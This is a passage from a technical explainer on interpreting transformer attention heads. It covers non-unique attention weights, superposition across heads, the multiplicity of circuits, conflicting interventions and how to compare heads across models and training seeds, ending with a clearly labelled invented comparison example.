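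Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't show that the head can produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. This is harder when key vectors have few entries, though they conclude that the weights can still fail to be unique. The alternatives are more limited if the keys are fixed and only the query can change. The query has as many entries as a key, and they must reproduce an output with $d_v$ entries. In many models the two sizes are equal, so there is usually no continuous range of alternatives, although a very different query could still give the same output.

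Brunner and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. They tested this "effective attention" on BERT, an early transformer with 64-dimensional values. It matched the ordinary weights in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and increasingly diverged from them in longer ones. In the ordinary weights, BERT's middle layers seemed to attend strongly to a token that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can include negative weights, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes a version whose weights are always positive and sum to 1.

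In the three-token example, effective attention is one third for each token whether the head attended to the two colours or only to the later word, so it doesn't describe what the head did in either case. A researcher with access to the activations can record the attention weights directly instead of inferring them from the output, so Brunner's result doesn't make those weights uncertain.

Recording the attention weights does not show whether the answer depended on them. Later layers receive only the head's output, which would be the same if all the attention moved from the two colours to the later word, so the answer would not change. Blocking the head's attention to "red" before the softmax can distinguish the two cases. The output changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) if the head reads the colours directly, and stays the same if it reads only the later word.

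### When one head is the wrong unit

Measurements of a single head can also mislead because a model may spread one behaviour over several heads and use each head for several behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition, and it would let a model have more attention behaviours than heads.

A toy model shows how heads can divide the work. It has one attention layer with two heads and reads a list of numbers. Two of these numbers are important, each between 1 and 4, and the pair determines the answer. For example, a list with 1 and 4 requires the answer 3. After training, each head usually attends almost entirely to one number, and the two heads have opposite preferences:

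| Head | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the list contains 3 and 4, head A attends to 3 and head B attends to 4. Each head raises the logits of several possible answers, but the correct answer is the only one whose logit both heads raise. Someone who measured only head A would conclude that 3 had outcompeted 4, when the model used both.

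The heads also use information about numbers they don't attend to. Head A attends to 4 only if the list contains neither 2 nor 3, so when it attends to 4, it doesn't need to raise the answers for pairs that include 2 or 3. A single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task, so this arrangement isn't the only solution.

Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary evidence of superposition in an 18-layer language model. The researchers trained a second network to imitate one of the model's layers using 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the values of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed roughly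 half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some behaviours are spread across layers too.

The researchers asked readers to treat these results like an informal talk at a lab meeting. Features that can combine heads also have more freedom to fit the data, so they might do somewhat better even without superposition. The practical risk still justifies adding up each colour word's contributions to the logit difference over all heads, and patching heads in groups as well as one at a time.

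### Many explanations for a tiny network

A circuit is a set of components, often with specific connections between them, that reproduces a behaviour when a researcher removes or replaces the rest of the network. Studies often refer to "the" circuit for a task, which implies that only one exists. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to try every possible circuit.

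One network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Interpreting each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms and searching for each in the network. Both algorithms passed a full set of patching tests, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

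As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. Exclusive-or also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, and a varied set of prompts would rule out many more candidates. Still, the result proves that more than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly.

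### Two studies of circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw a sequence of random words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and had to copy the next word. In four conditions the words came from a single frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth condition used mixed words as a control. The researchers ran an automated search three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The search replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

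Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which made them look specialised by frequency. But connections found in only one band also helped with the others. Adding them to a core shared by all conditions improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between that core and a full circuit.

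A separate test showed that their method can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The task resembles the iPhone prompts, where copying competes with recall.

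Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale kept the model and task the same but varied the analysis, including what the circuit search optimises, how it replaces activations, how it scores the result and how large a circuit may be. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

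Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation happens and how many components it involves. The statements from two randomly chosen analyses differed 73% of the time. About 48% of circuits placed the computation mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

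| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a sequence | Choosing between two names |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Mostly the method of analysis |
| Connections two circuits share | 37% to 76% on average, between bands | 4% for the median pair |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
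| Examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ first in what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same search procedure throughout, with the same settings for all circuits in a given model. Mahale compared circuits that answer different questions. More than half of those circuits came from a score called comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much a model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. A circuit can score well on this measure without being able to perform the task alone.

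Many of Mahale's circuits probably couldn't do the task. A third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. The lowest accuracy was 51%, which is about what guessing would give if a circuit counts as correct when it scores the right name above the wrong one, as is usual in this task. It is not surprising that such circuits aren't interchangeable with ones that reach 95%.

The two studies also judged similarity differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on whether circuits kept their accuracy on other frequency bands. Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including the sizes with high accuracy. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

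Neither agreement nor kappa is enough to show whether two circuits work the same way. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples by chance, so agreement of 78% to 93% doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. Circuits that do share one could still have a low kappa if they make unrelated mistakes. Mahale's analyses replaced the rest of the model's activations in different ways, which could cause such mistakes.

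Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion is also less secure under other kinds of ablation. With resample ablation, connections found in one band had a small but statistically significant advantage on that band. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, but in the largest model the gain on other bands was only 66% of the gain on the original band, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. Zero ablation damaged the three larger models so badly that it can't resolve the question.

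The evidence suggests that repeated searches with one reasonable method can find different but roughly interchangeable circuits, and that switching methods can change the conclusion. Mahale plans to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. That could help separate the effect of the method from that of the model, though the tasks would still differ.

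The first study also found a problem with a common way of testing circuits. Researchers often keep a selected component's entire output, even if the circuit includes only some of its connections. In the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore seem to explain a behaviour because of connections that the explanation leaves out.

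### When two interventions disagree

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied feedforward neurons instead of heads, but the results apply to interventions more generally. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz selected the neurons whose removal had the largest effects and set 12 of them to zero. This reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and new countries.

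When Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the answer barely changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs, not information about a particular capital. Zero ablation and resampling measured different things here, and the comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this.

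The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a question whose answer is Simba. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the intermediate name then scored higher than the correct answer, which never happened with random neurons.

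With only 12 neurons, all 4,096 subsets could be tested. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preferred answer, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where its lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, so this comparison needs an independent test.

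A small lead plausibly produces more alternatives because many weak edits can reverse it. The number of heads that can flip an answer is therefore hard to interpret in a study of competing inputs without the original logit difference. Activations from unrelated questions also typically reduced the correct answer's lead almost to zero, so part of the effect was just disruption.

### Can several circuits share one mechanism?

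Different sets of components can implement the same mechanism. In GPT-2 Small's two-name task, backup heads copy the correct name when researchers remove the name mover heads. Someone who found only the name movers and someone who found only the backups would list different heads but describe the same step, attending to a name and copying it. That description could be right even though neither list is unique.

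This reply works only if the shared mechanism makes predictions that could fail. An explanation as vague as "the model somehow uses the names" would fit any circuit. One circuit can also implement several mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover relied on different features depending on which name came first, so circuits with the same list of heads may still perform different computations.

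Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Two explanations that are equally useful for predicting or controlling a model's answers may both be acceptable if that is the goal. They become a problem when they lead to different edits. Suppose a head selects "red" in one explanation and a gate suppresses "blue" in the other. A researcher who wants to change the model then needs to know which is right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

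### Narrowing the alternatives

Repeating the search on different prompts separates stable parts of an explanation from accidental ones. In the Pythia models, 57% to 82% of the connections shared by all five conditions appeared in all three repeats, compared with only about 1% of those found in a single condition. Keeping only the connections that appeared in most repeats raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

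Using several types of intervention can expose effects that come from the method, as resampling did in the experiment with capitals. It also helps to run the analysis with several reasonable settings and report how many lead to the same conclusion. Mahale proposes requiring this for explanations that companies submit to regulators, with all the settings listed in advance.

New conflicts are the best way to separate explanations that fit the existing data equally well. Suppose a head attends to the label's colour whenever the model gives that colour as its answer. The head may look for information from labels, or it may follow whichever colour earlier layers already favour, as a copy-suppressing head does. The two explanations make different predictions about where the head will attend:

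| Test | If the head looks for labels | If the head follows earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary conflict that the label wins | Label's colour | Label's colour |
| A sentence warns that the label is out of date, and the model answers with the note's colour | Label's colour | Note's colour |
| The researcher adds a direction for the note's colour to the residual stream just before this head | Label's colour | Note's colour |

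Running more prompts like the first row would add little. The second and third rows can rule out at least one of the explanations if the researcher writes down the predictions before looking at the results. Campregher and colleagues used the same approach when they tested GPT-2's suppressing heads on true statements.

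## Comparing the competition across models

Head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of words that the model is about to repeat. The head with the same number in another model could do something different. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering them has no effect as long as each head keeps its own matrices. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orders. The order in a trained model depends on its random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that in small models trained with different seeds, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences, was head 0 of layer 1 in one model and head 6 of that layer in another.

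Similar behaviour doesn't show that two models work in the same way. All 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj tested recalled first values better than last ones, but they could do so for different reasons.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two models can correspond. The parts can have the same function, sit at a similar depth, develop at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Trott argues that only having the same function is strictly necessary.

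### Scoring heads by function

A comparison should use the same prompts for every model, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the prompts. The researcher runs the single-input checks on each model and keeps only the prompts that all of them pass. Reporting how many prompts each model fails is also useful, because including a weak model may leave only easy prompts.

Every head then gets three scores: the log-ratio of its attention to the two inputs, its direct effect on the logit difference, and the effect of patching it. The log-ratio alone may not distinguish a head that copies a name from one that suppresses it, because both can attend to the name equally strongly.

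To be comparable across models, patching effects should be expressed as a fraction of the gap in logit difference between the donor and target prompts. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.6 in a model where this gap is 3.0, and by 0.4 in a model where it is 1.0. Patching closes 20% of the gap in the first model and 40% in the second, although the raw effect is smaller in the second. Depth should again be a fraction of the total number of layers, with layers counted from 1 in every model.

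Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, used both scales. Their prompts contained a false claim, stated either confidently (the grass is "definitely purple") or doubtfully (an unverified rumour says it is purple). The models followed the confident version more often. The researchers then swapped the part of the activations that differs between confident and doubtful claims between matching prompts. This closed 68% of the gap between the two versions in Qwen2.5, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random swaps had almost no effect.

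These percentages are easy to misread. With $p_H$ and $p_L$ for how often the model follows the confident and the doubtful claim, the score is

$$\frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L} ,$$

where the arrow shows which prompt supplied the swapped part. The score adds the effects of both swaps. At 100% the two versions would give the same result, and at 200% they would have traded places. A score of 68% therefore means that the average swap moved the model's choices by 34% of the gap. The comparison also favours Qwen, because the researchers chose the layers in Qwen2.5-7B and edited the same relative depths in the other models. The best layers in Llama and OLMo may be elsewhere.

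It makes sense to compare whole distributions before looking for matching heads. One useful number is how many heads share the work. If $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$, the effective number of heads is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h |e_h|\right)^2}{\sum_h e_h^2} .$$

Four heads with effects of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.9, while ten heads with effects of 0.1 give 10. Noise in hundreds of unimportant heads raises this number, so getting a reliable value takes enough prompts to measure small effects well. In the iPhone experiments, editing a few heads barely changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The distribution of effects across heads could show whether competition in Llama involves more heads than in GPT-2 Small.

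The researcher can then pair the heads whose scores are most similar and test the pairs on a new kind of conflict, because a head can switch roles when the form of the conflict changes.

### Why training runs are the baseline

Two models with the same design and training text will differ if they start from different seeds. A claim that a certain architecture makes attention favour the label therefore needs a difference larger than the one between training runs. If each model has $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

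$$\bar x_A - \bar x_B \;\pm\; t \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}} ,$$

where $t$ is about 2.3 for five runs of each model. Using more prompts doesn't replace this. With 10,000 prompts and one run of each model, a researcher can measure the difference between those two models very precisely, but still can't tell whether it comes from the architecture or the seeds.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how a benchmark result can depend on the random seed. It tests whether language models improve if they first train on artificial bracket sequences. At 3 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points across all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that the bracket training helped or that it hurt.

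Cost is the main obstacle to training the same model with many seeds. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training its models with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 training runs, for a total of 10 seeds at each of five model sizes. Researchers can use these models to estimate how much a measurement varies between runs. The estimate is only a rough guide for other model families, but it is better than assuming no variation.

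### How stable attention heads are across training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation directly. They trained 24 kinds of small model with 50 seeds each and two versions of GPT-2 Small with 5 seeds each, for 1,210 models in total. The small models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of them had no feedforward blocks. They trained the small models on 2 billion tokens of text and the GPT-2 models on 9 billion.

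To compare two heads, the researchers gave both models the same prompt and recorded each head's attention from every position to every other. (They call these tables attention score matrices, but they contain the weights after the softmax.) They treated each table as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. They averaged this over 100 prompts, found the most similar head in the same layer of the other model, and averaged the best matches over all other runs:

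$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \; \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\big(A^m_h(p),\, A^n_{h'}(p)\big) .$$

Here $m$ is the run that head $h$ belongs to, $n$ is one of the $N-1$ other runs, $h'$ is a head in the same layer of that run, and $A(p)$ is the attention table for prompt $p$. A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The final layers were more stable than the middle ones. When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, stability rose only slightly and the pattern stayed the same. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads spread further into neighbouring layers.

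The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in models with more layers. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. The 12-layer models also had different training data and fewer seeds, so comparing the 2-layer and 8-layer models is a better test of the effect of depth. The gap was slightly smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8, but this may be because a head's best match among 16 heads will be closer by chance than its best match among 8.

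Bali and colleagues trained half of the models with the Adam optimiser and half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper models and in those without feedforward blocks, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. The researchers suspected that large weights cause instability, because layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. In the models with at least four layers, the correlation between query matrix size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The 2-layer models provide no evidence here, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The size of the query matrix is also hard to interpret on its own, because smaller keys can cancel out larger queries.

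A more serious weakness is that the measure can match heads that have different functions. Suppose two heads from different runs each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token, and one gives the remaining 0.2 to "red" while the other gives it to "blue". The cosine similarity for that position is 0.94, although the heads favour opposite inputs. Attention sinks can therefore make heads look stable. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the same layer resembled each other most in early and late layers. A head in those layers has many similar candidates to match, which may explain part of the dip in the middle layers.

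Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but some of this fall comes from how stability is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token agree only at the first token, so their similarity is 0.2 with 5 tokens and 0.02 with 50.

The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, but the researchers measured it differently. Their measure compares which prompts have similar activations to each other in each model, and it ignores rotations of those activations. The two scores aren't on the same scale, so it's uncertain how much more stable the residual stream is. Still, the result fits the idea that different heads can write similar information.

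Bali and colleagues also removed each head of one run and recorded how much worse the model's predictions got. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more relative to the other heads in their layer. The correlations were small and noisy, so the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

The study casts doubt on claims that a circuit is universal when the evidence comes from a single training run, particularly if the circuit depends on middle-layer heads. It doesn't show that the circuits differ, because it didn't test whether the runs solved a given task in different ways. Two heads in one run could together do what a single head does in another. The largest models tested had 124 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

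### Same task, different heads

In a smaller experiment, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did test one task across seeds. It trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model had to repeat later. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In the other five runs, the method picked heads in the last three of the eight layers.

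The paper concludes that all six runs use different heads, and according to a figure caption, removing one run's heads has no effect in another run. A table contradicts the caption. In a second run, removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as the first run's lowered accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than removing the heads selected for the second run. Xu takes this to mean that both runs use these four heads. But the random control in the second run covered only late layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

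Trott's own experiment suggests that the point in training when a type of head appears is more consistent than its layer. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) in all four sizes. The layer varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention, so these heads may not all have had the same effect on the output.

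### Across model sizes and training time

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including the two-name task, and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

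Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head L4H6 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching on three steps to test whether the method of solving the task had changed too. Heads that detect the repeated name pass information to the S-inhibition heads, which influence the name movers, which copy the correct name. For each step, they divided the effect of removing the expected heads by the effect of removing all heads that could have contributed. The resulting shares were generally above 50% and changed little after the circuit had formed, including in the larger models. The combined share for the name movers and copy-suppressing heads was above 70%.

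This is good evidence that the same steps recur within one family, but the study's design makes agreement somewhat more likely. The researchers worked out the steps in fully trained Pythia models, then looked for them elsewhere. They counted a head only if it passed a test for the expected function and helped with the task. They used one training run per size. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, so the raw number of heads in a circuit is a poor basis for comparing models.

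Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar regularity in their sequence-copying task. In all five Pythia models, the odds of belonging to the core set of heads shared across all word frequencies were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for heads that attend to the previous token as for other heads.

### Across model families

Results differ more between model families. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to in the two-name task, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

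| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the same layers | +3 | −10 | −1 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −4 | −7 | −11 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu found similar differences between models on three other tasks and concluded that the procedure carries over to new models but the circuit doesn't.

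The result for Pythia seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers are central in Pythia models of several sizes. Xu's method of selecting heads could explain the conflict. Xu chose heads by their attention, which doesn't show whether a head copies a name or suppresses it, whereas Tigges and colleagues also tested what each head writes. Some of the differences between model families may therefore come from which heads happened to pass the attention test.

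The comparison also depends on the measure of success. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu interprets this as two separate mechanisms, one that picks the winner and one that sets its margin. A simpler explanation is that the correct name was still ahead, which would leave accuracy unchanged. OLMoE also preferred a word that wasn't a name in about 41% of the prompts, so its accuracy reflects competition with ordinary words as well as between the two names.

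Xu used only one training run of each model, so random seeds could explain some of the differences between models. Models with the same name can also differ. Xu reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scores the correct name higher in only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study by Wang and colleagues. The 124-million-parameter model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is a GPT-2-style model trained on different text, and Xu may have used it for this comparison too.

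Models within a family may be more alike. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that heads for different reasoning functions have similar distributions in two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and two Yi models. The evidence is a visual comparison of heatmaps, with no baseline from different seeds.

### What breaks a comparison

Several technical differences between models can look like differences in how inputs compete.

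| Difference | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisers | A colour is one token in one model and two in the other | Use only words that are single tokens in both |
| Shared keys and values | Patching one key changes several heads at once | Patch the heads' outputs |
| Gates | The log-ratios agree, but one model's heads write much less | Calculate contributions after the gates |
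| Attention sinks | Both inputs have lower weights, with the same ratio | Compare log-ratios and report the sink's weight |
| Instruction tuning | Base and tuned versions of one model differ as much as two families | Compare base models with base models |
| Readouts | One model's readout is at chance even when both inputs agree | Drop those layers or use patching |

Requiring words to be tokenised the same way across models can rule out whole groups of prompts. Xu used only words that were single tokens in all three models, which excluded every year from 1900 to 1999 from a task about dates.

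*Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) notes that sharing keys and values between attention heads changes a model's parameters but leaves the softmax exact, so log-ratios keep their meaning. But if groups of four heads share their keys, a layer with 32 heads has only 8 sets of keys, and treating the 32 heads as independent would make a difference between models look more certain than it is.

Sinks can also mislead the search for heads. In one of Xu's tasks, the prompt says where two people live and asks about one of them, so two cities compete. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia 1B that most clearly attended to the correct city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. After Xu excluded such heads and chose again, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion would have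 failed in OLMo, where all five selected heads attended mainly to the first token but three of them helped the model answer.

Some heads matter for almost everything a model does. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few such heads in the first or second layer of every Llama model it tested and in two Qwen models. Without them, the models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. One of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B attends almost entirely to the first token. Removing it would probably disrupt any competition between inputs, so each head with a large effect should also be tested on an unrelated task.

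Tuning can make one model rely more on memory and another rely more on the prompt, so a comparison of two tuned models may show a difference that the base models don't have. Each chat model's template also adds its own marker tokens around the prompt, which shifts the answer position and changes its distance from both inputs.

Readouts cause problems mostly in early layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for heads involved in conflicts between two facts that a model has memorised. The most important heads were mostly in the last layers, but Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B also had some in the first layer. According to the paper, the logit lens is less reliable there, so it isn't clear whether these two models really differ from the others.

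### A comparison sheet for two models

This example compares two invented models on the prompts about Anna's key. Model A has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and model B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each has five training runs, and 412 of 600 prompts pass the checks in all ten runs. The donor for patching is the same prompt with "label" and "note" swapped. The researcher chose the measurements in advance and selected the strongest heads on separate prompts. All numbers in the table are invented.

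| Measurement | Model A, five runs | Mean | Model B, five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in logit difference between donor and target | 2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.7, 1.9, 1.8, 2.0, 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of the gap closed by patching the strongest 5% of heads | 58%, 66%, 52%, 63%, 61% | 60% | 45%, 51%, 41%, 47%, 46% | 46% |
| Depth at which patching the last position closes half the gap | 0.50, 0.63, 0.46, 0.67, 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59, 0.72, 0.53, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.63 |

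Patching the strongest heads closes 14 percentage points more of the gap in model A than in model B. The 95% interval runs from about 7 to 21 points, so the difference is larger than the seed baseline. The competition seems to depend on a smaller share of the heads in model A. In raw logits, the effect is about 1.8 in model A and 0.8 in model B, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the whole gap is larger in model A.

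The depths differ by 0.07, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.19. This difference might be real, but five runs aren't enough to distinguish it from the variation between seeds.

With only one run of each model, the researcher could have found a difference in depth anywhere from −0.14 to 0.26. In 6 of the 25 possible pairings, the information would have seemed to arrive later in model A, the reverse of what the averages suggest. The share closed by the strongest heads is higher in model A in all 25 pairings.
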